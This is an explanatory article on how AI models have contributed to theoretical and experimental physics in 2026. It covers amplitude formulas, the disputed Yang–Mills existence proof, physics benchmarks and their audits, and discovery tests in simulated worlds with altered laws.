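Physicists also know the equations for many problems but haven't worked out all of the consequences. These are the physics problems most like the ones AI systems have solved in mathematics, because the rules are fixed and people can check the answer. An early success in February 2026 concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force.

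### A formula for gluons

A scattering amplitude is a complex number whose squared magnitude gives the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide or decay. To find it, physicists draw every process that could lead to that outcome as a Feynman diagram, turn each diagram into a mathematical term and add up the terms. At tree level, the simplest approximation, they keep only the diagrams without closed loops. Even so, the number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, n. The total is sometimes remarkably simple. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published a one-term formula for any number of gluons, as long as two have negative helicity and the rest positive. (Helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion.)

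In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) explain the standard argument that a tree amplitude is zero if only one gluon has negative helicity. Each gluon contributes a polarisation vector, and every term in the amplitude must multiply each of these vectors by another one or by a momentum. Physicists have some freedom in how they write the vectors, and with a single negative gluon they can usually make the product of any two zero. Each of the n vectors must then be multiplied by a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta, so every term is zero.

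This choice of vectors involves dividing by a quantity that compares the negative gluon's momentum with each of the others. In a special alignment that Guevara and colleagues call half-collinear, that quantity is zero, so the choice is impossible and the argument fails. In ordinary spacetime, gluons with real momenta can have this alignment only if they are completely parallel. The new amplitudes exist only for complex momenta or in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. No detector could record one of these decays, but theorists use such settings to study a theory's structure.

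The physicists Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger already suspected that the amplitudes were not always zero. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, Guevara had worked out an extremely complicated expression for them, which the three could not simplify. They gave it to ChatGPT in spring 2025, but "It just fumbled," Strominger said. The team calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. The amplitude has one term for three gluons, two for four, eight for five and 32 for six.

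Alex Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's who had joined OpenAI, invited him to try again with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes what each model did. GPT-5.2 Pro, which was publicly available, greatly simplified the expressions for the case in which one gluon decays into all the others. It then spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any n. Apart from some standard factors, the amplitude is:

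A = ½[s(2, 3) + s(1, 2)] × ½[s(3, 4) + s(1, 2+3)] × … × ½[s(n−1, n) + s(1, 2+…+(n−1))]

Each s is +1 or −1, the sign of a quantity that compares two momenta, and "2+3" stands for the combined momentum of gluons 2 and 3. The six-gluon amplitude has four factors instead of 32 terms. A factor is +1 or −1 if its two signs agree and 0 if they differ, so the whole amplitude is zero if the signs differ in any factor.

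An internal version of GPT-5.2 with extra software around it then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The published proof starts from a recursion that adds up contributions from every way of dividing the outgoing gluons into consecutive groups. With six gluons in total, there are 16 such divisions. In this kind of decay, any group of two or more gluons contributes zero, so only the division into single gluons remains, and it gives the formula.

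The physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building large amplitudes from smaller ones. It also obeys Weinberg's soft theorem, which fixes how an amplitude behaves as one particle's energy falls to zero.

Lupsasca called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. That is generous, since people had chosen the problem, found the loophole and worked out the cases from which the model generalised. Still, the models did something that three experts had tried and failed to do, and Strominger said the experts might never have managed it. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study who had been curious about these processes for about 15 years, said he had long felt that computers might be able to automate the search for simple formulas.

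Shalyt and colleagues classify the result as a new equation. They put Kepler's laws in the same category, but unlike those laws, the result follows from a theory physicists already had.

### Gravitons and the missing prompts

In March, the same team extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of gravity. The usual argument that single-minus tree amplitudes are zero has the same loophole for gravitons (*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the team gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it for the corresponding gravitational amplitudes. The model found them using the directed matrix-tree theorem, which replaces a sum over branching networks with a single determinant. It also wrote a first draft of the paper, and much of the remaining work was checking.

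This is another new equation within existing theory. OpenAI presented it as a small step towards reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity. The step is small because tree-level amplitudes leave out loops, where the serious problems with quantum gravity begin. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), by other theorists, derives the usual zero by another route and mentions the half-collinear amplitudes as a recent exception.

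It is hard to tell how much help the models had. The gluon paper contains one sentence on what the models did, and OpenAI's announcement includes neither the prompts nor a description of the software around the internal model. For the gravitons, OpenAI released a transcript of the first exchange, but not of the later ones, in which the team and the model connected the amplitudes to a known symmetry. Any specialist can check the formulas, so these gaps don't make them less reliable. But a model that finds a formula at the first attempt has done more than one that physicists had to correct a dozen times, and readers cannot tell which happened with the gluons.

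### The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a much larger result about the theory that describes gluons. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first theory of this type in 1954. Physicists now use such theories for every fundamental force except gravity, and get their predictions from approximations and simulations. According to the physics blog 4gravitons, in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), nobody had proved that the exact theory makes sense as mathematics, which is what mathematicians mean when they ask whether it "exists".

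A common way to construct such a theory is to start with a grid of points in a finite box, where everything is well defined, and then make the grid finer and the box larger. The hard part is proving that the results approach a sensible limit. OpenAI's proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed for this in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the prize problem, told Mint in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

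OpenAI's model wrote a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks, exists in four dimensions. It had written the proof by 9 September and completed a Lean version on 16 October. The version in ordinary mathematical language is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean code runs to about a million lines. OpenAI gave the material to five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. They accepted the result on 10 November but said they did not claim to fully understand the long version.

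Lean had already verified the logic, so the committee mainly checked whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a Cambridge team had found a mismatch of this kind between OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes and the accompanying paper. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that the formal theorem was at first a bit too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction.

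Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that this amounts to half of the Millennium Prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes Arthur Jaffe and Witten, who exclude "weak existence" from the official problem unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit. Weak existence roughly means that some sequence of finer grids and larger boxes approaches a limit, though another sequence might approach a different one. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it has not proved the limit for an infinitely large box is unique, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*.

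Woit has a fair point about the wording, but Jaffe, who helped write it, was on the committee that accepted the existence result. The disagreement is about what the prize requires and does not affect the proof of the stated theorem.

OpenAI also announced proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of quarks and gluons, and for a "unified completion of the Standard Model", but these wider claims are less well supported. On 25 November, the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material and marked it as unassessed. Woit argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the supposed completion has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it contains no Higgs field, which physicists need to explain why many particles have mass.

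The other part of the prize problem, the mass gap, was still open in late November. Solving it requires a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) described the mass gap as a key feature of the strong force. Mint reported that a proof might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. Witten thinks a proof is probably "pretty far off", partly because nobody has done for the mass gap what Balaban did for existence.

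The existence proof contains no new claim about nature, because no experiment could contradict it. Physicists adopted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match their measurements, and the proof does not change those predictions. If a mathematician had instead proved that the exact theory does not exist, the approximations would still match every past measurement, and physicists would probably conclude that the theory fails at distances shorter than any experiment has reached. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" but does not expect it to change how physicists work.

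The result also doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of discovery. It is closest to a new solution, an answer to a question posed within an old framework, because it gives physicists no new law or set of principles. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg, told Head Topics that the problem suited a language model because the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could verify the answer line by line. Quantum gravity has none of these advantages, and physicists must first choose the right principles.

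### Fifty unpublished problems

Testing AI systems on a fixed set of problems measures how often they succeed, whereas famous results may be the best of many attempts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 research problems from specialists, whose answers nobody had published. The problems range from fluid flow to black holes, and each would typically take a world expert about a day or less.

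In one problem, agents had to find when information starts to escape from a particular model of a black hole in four dimensions. Raju and several colleagues had published a similar calculation in five dimensions. The agents had to recognise the connection, adapt the equations and solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations become singular. This took Raju about a day, even with his old calculation to start from. Two of the weaker agents simply reused the five-dimensional formulas.

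GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with one prompt each. The run cost $116, or $2.37 per correct answer. Without web access, Astra solved 46, so it must have learned much of the specialist literature in training.

The researchers had initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. Understanding AI reported that when they gave Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its replies attributed the mistakes to the experts. The experts checked, found subtle errors in their own work and corrected them. This process would not have caught a mistake that Astra and an expert had both made, which was possible because some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems.

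Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because solving them means applying known techniques to a new case. The solutions are new and some are publishable, but they are of modest importance. Each agent had only one run, and with 50 problems, Astra's score is compatible with a true success rate of about 90%.

The one problem Astra missed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either. Of all the problems, this one most resembles discovering a law, because a physicist also starts with data and must work out what produced them. But the solution also depended on a play on words in the question, so it would be a mistake to infer much from this one failure.

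Models scored much lower in *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on the consequences of changing the theoretical conditions of published work. Five models solved between 19% and 74% of these 43 problems without reference material. Four did better with tools, but still made conceptual errors. The scores may be lower because reasoning about altered assumptions is harder for the models than extending a familiar calculation, or because some of the reference answers are wrong, as they have been in other physics tests.

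### The Yale audit

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined such errors in six widely used tests. The team, mostly from Yale, had physicists review answers in their own specialities. For four of the tests, they took the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt and looked for the cause.

| Test | Marked wrong | Flawed question or reference answer | Grading error | Model error |
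|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Some of the errors in the questions and grading were elementary. In a problem about a rope around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The reference answer, (√6/18)P, is equal to this, but the grading program gave the model no credit. Another question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two conventions to use, although they give answers that differ by a factor of four.

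The corrections greatly raised scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored about 32% on CritPt, a test of research-level problems, but averaged 87.5% on the questions the auditors retained.

The audit's share of real failures, 12 in 250, does not apply to the model's failures in general, because the auditors selected questions that a strong model failed every time. This selection was bound to include many questions with faulty reference answers, and it left out questions that the model sometimes got right. Even on the corrected version of HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 21% of its attempts. The scores before and after correction also come from different sets of questions. The auditors dropped 86 flawed questions out of 202 from HLE-Physics. For CritPt, they kept 54 of the 56 questions they reviewed and lacked the experts to review the other 14.

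In one of the remaining mistakes, the model treated the landing points of a projectile's fragments as if all the fragments had landed at the same moment. In another, it copied a minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity. Both times it started from a correct result but didn't check whether it applied.

The audit covered only questions with definite answers, and Ansari and colleagues had much less success with open problems in theoretical physics. They gave agents several of these problems, using methods that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, says in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* that he expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult.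 But he thinks interesting physics starts with something confusing, and that it is not yet clear whether AI can take research from there to the end.

### What physicists use the systems for

Several physicists told Understanding AI how their work has changed. During an interview, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard counted 20 sessions running on his computer, each with 10 to 20 agents working on a different problem. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the incorrect solutions in Raju's test, keeps agents running around the clock. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to comment on in almost all of them. Juan Maldacena, an eminent theorist, uses AI to search the literature and do some calculations, and says many colleagues find it helpful for calculations that used to be too long.

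Schwartz gets free tokens from Anthropic, and Karch gets a free subscription from OpenAI. Some of the heaviest users are therefore people the companies have chosen to support, and their experience may not be typical.

Daniel Harlow of MIT has seen much less change. He said that most of the work in his area is figuring out what to do, and that he is about 95% done by the time he has a calculation to perform. An agent that calculated instantly would therefore save him only about 5% of his time. A physicist who spends 80% of a project calculating could finish it five times as fast with the same agent.

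The mathematical paper *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) gives an unusually precise account of what the researchers and AI models each contributed. The researchers developed the main ideas themselves between April 2025 and February 2026. In the final stages, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol proved seven technical lemmas and propositions, which the researchers reviewed before including. ChatGPT had also been extremely helpful earlier, in conversations about existing mathematical tools.

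Physicists posted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory to the main online archive between January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual increase in the previous two decades was 8%. Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but scientifically sound. No one has time to read them all, so the number of worthwhile papers is unknown.

Raju and his co-authors think that agents still lack taste, the sense of which problems are interesting. When they asked agents to propose new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a person might find dull. In their experience, agents are also not good at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting, as good researchers often do. They acknowledge that they have no measurements to support these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

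Physicists have traditionally developed this judgement partly by doing calculations. Karch said that students who work through enough problems eventually learn the concepts behind them, but he does not know how students will learn them if AI does the routine work. Raju has stopped taking new PhD students until he has a better idea of what their futures might look like.

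## Finding unknown laws by experiment

Before anyone can calculate the consequences of a law, somebody has to find it. Physicists usually do this by experiment, in a loop with five steps:

1. Notice something that doesn't fit.
2. Ask a question about it that an experiment could answer.
3. Design a test for which rival explanations predict different results.
4. Revise the explanation if the results contradict it.
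5. Stop when the evidence is good enough, but not sooner.

Real physics is a poor test of whether a language model can discover laws by experiment, because the model may have memorized them. Researchers therefore invent worlds with altered physics, whose laws the model cannot have memorized. Knowledge of real physics can even be a handicap in these worlds, since the obvious first guess is the familiar law, which is wrong there.

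### DiscoverPhysics

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 such worlds, each a simulation of moving particles, and tested 11 models on them. An agent chooses where to put its test particles, how fast to launch them and when to measure them, whereas the transformer in the orbit experiment was given its data. The simulator returns the measurements with random noise. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data. After at most 16 rounds, it submits an explanation in words and a Python program that predicts how particles move.

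The prediction score is the mean squared error on particles the agent has never seen, divided by how much their positions vary. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation using a rubric that experts wrote for that world. To pass, an agent needs a prediction score below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Each model made five attempts at every world.

| Model | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts | Average explanation score | Prediction error |
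|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 (best open-weight model) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |

The best model passed in half the worlds when one success in five attempts counted as a pass. A single attempt would succeed about a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. Its predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth round. Opus improved at both predicting and explaining up to the sixteenth round. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants. A wrong law adjusted this way can still predict well, at least in conditions like those the agent has already measured.

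The explanation score also has problems. In a two-dimensional world with "fractional" gravity, Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an error of 0.0005, but the judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it did not identify the fractional operator, a generalisation of the mathematics behind ordinary gravity. If the fraction is one half, that operator produces an exact inverse-square force in two dimensions, with a constant of 0.159. Qwen's fitted constant was 0.17, so it may well have found the right force and lost marks for not naming the operator.

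The failures on hidden structure are more convincing. In one world, 10 invisible particles pulled on the test particles alongside 20 visible ones, much as dark matter seems to pull on galaxies. Neither of the two best models proposed hidden particles in any run. In one run, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. Another world had three kinds of particles, one of them repulsive, but in all ten runs the models gave every particle the same strength.

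A third difficult world had a small extra dimension. The force follows an inverse-square law at short range but falls off more slowly at long range, as one over the distance. An agent that measures at only one range can find a law that works well at that range but fails at the other.

Two runs of Opus on the same world, where the force periodically reversed direction, show how much depends on the choice of experiment. In one run, Opus saw the particles' velocities oscillate, measured over much longer times and worked out that the force depended on time. In the other, its early measurements suggested a steady force inversely proportional to distance. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, over which a steady force and an oscillating one look almost the same. Every result seemed to confirm its law, and it submitted the wrong answer after five of the 16 rounds.

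Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 classify the causes of failure in 50 runs where it or GPT-5.5 had predicted badly. It attributed 8 of its own 30 failures mainly to experiments that could not separate rival hypotheses, and 6 to never considering the right kind of law. Of GPT-5.5's 20 failures, 9 also came from never considering the right kind of law, and another 8 came from programs that broke down when particles passed very close together, which is more a programming mistake than a scientific one. Opus was classifying its own work, so the exact counts are only a rough guide.

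### LongChang

An agent in DiscoverPhysics knows from the start that it has to find a law, so it never has to notice that anything is odd. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes LongChang, a test that removes this help. It put 12 models in a simulated glass room containing balls, boxes and sometimes coloured floor tiles. The instructions asked them to explore freely and report what they learned, with no research task and no hint that the physics might be unusual.

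One of the 15 scenes followed ordinary physics, and each of the others had one altered law. In one scene, heavier objects fell more slowly, and in another, every third collision between the red and blue balls made both jump. The models could push, throw, hold and move objects for up to 100 turns. They could also design their own tools, such as a pendulum to check whether gravity was tilted.

A report counted as a discovery only if GPT-6.1 Sol judged that it identified the law, including the conditions under which the law applied, and that the recorded experiments supported every claim. GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none.

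The team then varied the conditions for Astra. The percentage for each condition is based on 42 runs, three in each of the 14 altered scenes.

| Condition | Discovery rate | Discoveries in 42 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration, 100 turns | 16.7% | 7 |
| A law-finding task and a clue about the scene | 28.6% | 12 |
| Free exploration, 500 turns | 14.3% | 6 |
| No tool building | 4.8% | 2 |

The extra turns made no difference because Astra stopped after about 40 turns on average under either limit, sometimes with questions still open. Nearly all its reports (97.6%) passed the evidence check, but only 19.0% identified the law. Astra usually failed by stopping with a true but incomplete finding. For example, it showed that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the attraction depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. The clue helped, but Astra still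 missed the law in most runs, so noticing the oddity was not its only difficulty.

Claude Opus 5, by contrast, identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, as often as Astra made full discoveries, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. One unsupported claim is enough to fail a report, and Opus may have made more claims that could fail because it explored for 86 turns on average, compared with Astra's 39. But weak evidence was common. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of all reports for false or unsupported claims. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, decided that a decorative grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. The ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result.

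### The ball that pauses

In Scene 15 of LongChang, a hidden force drives a red ball north. Pushing or throwing any movable object in the room switches the force off for ten seconds. This law is hard to find because the natural way to study a ball is to push it, and every push switches off the force.

When the red ball stopped after a push, Astra at first concluded that no lasting force was acting on it. Later, while Astra was holding the blue ball, the red one began to move by itself. Astra postponed a planned collision test to measure how long the red ball took to restart. It then pushed the blue ball to see whether that would also reset the delay. The push did, which ruled out the idea that only a push on the red ball mattered. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its original plan.

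Astra also built a weighing pan to compare the two balls' loads. The red ball drifted off the pan, so Astra added walls and got stable readings. Even so, its discovery rate in this scene was only one in three.

In Scene 12, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue by itself. More collisions between a red ball and a blue one could not have distinguished these explanations, because both predict the same result. Astra instead collided two red balls, which would both stay red if they exchanged colours and both turn blue if they flipped. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

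LongChang also uses records of earlier explorations to create harder scenes. In one, the red ball's force stays off while the blue ball is inside a grey square, even after the ten seconds have passed. Astra did not find the full laws in any of the three new scenes, although all its reports passed the evidence check.

### Judges, small samples and missing human scores

In both tests, the same company made the judge and the winning model. DiscoverPhysics offers some evidence against favouritism, since the Claude judge rated GPT-5.5's explanations above those of Opus 4.7 when both had eight rounds or fewer. LongChang has no comparable check. Its judge and its only successful model are both OpenAI's, and so is GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the second-highest pass rate for evidence. OpenAI's models may have done well because of how the company trains them to report results, or because the judge prefers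 a familiar style. Having people or another company's model mark the reports again would help to separate these explanations.

LongChang's samples are also small. A change from 7 discoveries to 12, or from 7 to 2, would not be statistically significant by the usual standard even if all the runs were independent, and runs in the same scene are not. Clues and tools plausibly help, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Astra made one fewer discovery with 500 turns, a difference too small to be evidence of any effect.

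Neither DiscoverPhysics nor LongChang reports how people perform. LongChang used no human testers, and a physics graduate alone in the glass room might also miss that pushing one ball affects another. The tests show that the best models tested often fail at experimental discovery, but they don't establish whether people would do better. Stronger models have also come out since. DiscoverPhysics predates Astra, and LongChang did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

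The worlds are simpler than the real one, with few objects and no faulty instruments. Most of their laws also resemble ideas that physicists have already written about, such as dark matter and extra dimensions. A model that works out such a law has recognised a known idea in an unfamiliar setting, which is useful but easier than inventing a new one.

### Unfamiliar frameworks and unused evidence

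In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) studied the models' reasoning separately by not letting them choose experiments. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language. They had to infer rules from these observations, restate them precisely, predict new cases and review their own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session, and each model made five attempts at three frameworks.

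In one framework, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so an object stops the instant a push ends. In another, Aristotle's mechanics, heavier bodies fall faster. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts in each of these two. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, and the models passed none of their attempts.

The models made 60 numerical predictions about Decay World and got the direction of change right every time, but the size was wrong in 23. In those cases they had usually fallen back on ordinary physics and applied the decay to energy. The amplitude of a spring oscillating at 10 cm should shrink by 1% a second, to 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 cm, after 100 seconds. If the energy shrank at that rate instead, the amplitude would still be 6.1 cm, because a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude.

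The pass rates partly reflect how strict the rules were. Zhang banned words such as "energy" and "acceleration", and a model could fail for using one even to say that it didn't apply. The wrong numbers in Decay World are better evidence of a problem with the models' physics. The models also reviewed their own work poorly, reporting no errors in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained one.

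Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for such lapses in agents' working records. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In 68% of the records, an agent gathered some evidence but did not use it. Only 26% of the records showed an agent revising a belief because a result refuted it, and only 7% showed an agent testing one hypothesis in several independent ways.

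The 68% figure covers any unused evidence, including results that agreed with the agent, so it doesn't show how often agents ignored evidence against them, as people sometimes say. Some runs outside the 26% may have produced nothing to refute, so we can't assume that agents resisted refutation in the other 74%. The models were also old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b), and Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling. Still, DiscoverPhysics contains similar cases from newer models. In the world with three kinds of particle, GPT-5.5 ran four fits in a row that left the same large error and never tried a different kind of law.

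### AI systems in real laboratories

Agents have begun to run real experiments, mostly in optics, where a computer can control nearly everything on the bench. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform*, connected a team of language-model agents called Qiushi Engine to a laser, a device that shapes the beam, a diffuser that scrambles it and cameras. In about six hours, the agents repeated a published experiment on focusing light through a scattering material, using different equipment from the original. One agent, assigned to criticise the others' claims, judged that the data did not support a further claim about reconstructing images, and a follow-up experiment confirmed its doubts.

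The system then tested a recent theory about how the coherence of light limits the range of responses an experimenter can produce. The measurements agreed with the theory in every case where it made a definite prediction. But the bench produces only coherent light, so the system had to calculate the responses for less coherent light from its measurements instead of observing them.

For its last study, Qiushi Engine received only a broad theme, optical computing for AI. Over 21 hours and 146 million tokens, it developed four ideas, one of which was to make two light beams carry out a calculation. If the beams have amplitudes a and b where they meet, a camera records

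|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2 Re(a*b)

The last term depends on both inputs together. The system isolated this kind of term at many points on the camera by repeating the measurement at four relative phases. Using these terms, a simple program could tell whether two inputs were the same or different, which it could not do by adding up separate contributions from each input.

Yang and colleagues call this a previously unreported physical mechanism. The term is ordinary interference, which physicists have understood since the nineteenth century, but producing many such terms in a scattering material and using them to compare inputs may be new. In Shalyt and colleagues' terminology, that is a new solution rather than a new law. It is still impressive that the system chose the idea and tested it on real equipment without a person specifying the experiment.

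Other systems have worked on narrower tasks. At Yale, Claude shapes the laser pulses that hit rubidium atoms, and can do a week of human work in a night, according to The News International. QuEra, a quantum computing company, let Claude experiment with a laser that loses its frequency lock. Engineers turned the recovery methods it found into an ordinary control program, which restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials, as *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* (2026) reported. Most repairs took under six seconds, compared with five to ten minutes for a specialist. This is very useful, but it is maintenance of one subsystem on a test bench.

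### Designing experiments by search

AI's most established use here is designing experiments, which does not require a language model. As a student in Vienna, the physicist Mario Krenn was in a group that could not find an arrangement of optical parts to demonstrate a quantum effect. He described the parts mathematically and left a program searching through combinations overnight. By morning it had found one that worked, according to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*.

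Krenn co-wrote a review of such methods, published in Nature in September 2026. Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments* reports that in several of the reviewed studies, the computer's designs matched or beat those of specialists, and that laboratories have since built some of the computer's designs. People still choose the question and decide what counts as a good result. They may also have to work out why a design succeeds. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* describes an improved gravitational-wave detector that nobody could explain.

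*GRACE* (2026), an agent built on a language model, can read a paper about a particle-physics experiment, build a simple simulation of the experiment and propose changes to the detector. It has been tested only in simulation.

A simulation contains the laws that its programmers put in, so a design program can make an instrument better at measuring an effect that someone has already described. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) proposes tuning a whole collider experiment to find a target signal within a fixed budget, which requires somebody to specify the signal first. An instrument tuned closely to one expected effect might be worse at detecting an unexpected one.

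### What apparatus, time and money allow

An agent in DiscoverPhysics gets its results as soon as the simulator has run, and a failed experiment wastes almost nothing. Qiushi Engine's main measurement took 1,025 separate exposures, but on existing equipment. Agents work best in laboratories like these, with fast measurements and controls that a computer can operate. Agents also have to tell a real effect from a fault in the apparatus. *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (2026) describes this problem in optics, where a change in the signal may come from the light, the detector or a slow drift in the material.

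Particle physics is much slower. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) explains that designing a new facility takes experts years because thousands or even millions of settings affect one another. AI may shorten the design work considerably, but it does much less to shorten the digging of a tunnel or the wait for rare events. A thousand copies of an agent would also still have to share one accelerator.

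Quantum gravity is an extreme case. Physicists expect gravity's quantum effects to become strong when particles collide at around the Planck energy, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. That is about 10¹⁵ times the energy reached at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator ever built, where collisions have reached 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV. With magnets of the same strength, a collider's ring has to grow in proportion to the energy, so the Large Hadron Collider's 27-kilometre circumference would have to increase to about 2,500 light years.

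The effects of quantum gravity should be tiny at energies that physicists can reach. A common rough estimate of their size is the square of the ratio of the reachable energy to the Planck energy, or about 10⁻³⁰. Two theories can therefore disagree completely about what happens at the Planck energy and still predict the same readings on every existing instrument. Single gravitons would also be extremely hard to detect. Tony Rothman and Stephen Boughn calculated in 2006 that a perfect detector with the mass of Jupiter, in close orbit around a neutron star, would detect about one every ten years.

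Cheaper tests are possible. Astronomers can look for small effects that build up as light crosses the universe, or for traces of quantum gravity from the Big Bang. Some physicists hope to test whether two tiny masses can become entangled through gravity alone. Observing this entanglement would be good evidence that gravity is quantum, but it would not rule out either string theory or loop quantum gravity.

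A sufficiently capable AI might help decide between two theories by finding a measurable difference that everyone else missed, showing that one theory contradicts itself, or designing a far more sensitive detector. But if both theories are consistent and differ only in effects too small to measure with any instrument anyone can build, no intelligence could choose between them by experiment.

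## Inventing new principles: the case of general relativity

Physicists have occasionally found the right theory before any experiment required it. The best-known example is general relativity. Einstein completed it in 1915, when Newton's law of gravitation still agreed with almost every measurement. General relativity was a new framework, and no AI system had made a discovery of that kind when Shalyt and colleagues published their review in July 2026.

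### How Einstein reached the theory

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity covered observers moving at constant velocity, but not accelerating ones. It also conflicted with Newton's law of gravity. Newton's law implied that if the Sun suddenly moved, the Earth would feel the change at once, whereas in special relativity no influence travels faster than light.

In 1907, while writing a review of relativity, Einstein realized that a man falling from a roof feels no gravity. If he lets go of an apple, it floats beside him. Conversely, a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space would see every object she released drop to the floor at the same rate, as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same thing within a small region, which is known as the equivalence principle.

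The principle explained why two kinds of mass in Newton's theory are equal. One determines how strongly gravity pulls an object, and the other determines how strongly the object resists acceleration. Newton's theory doesn't require them to be equal, but experiments had shown that they agree to about one part in a billion.

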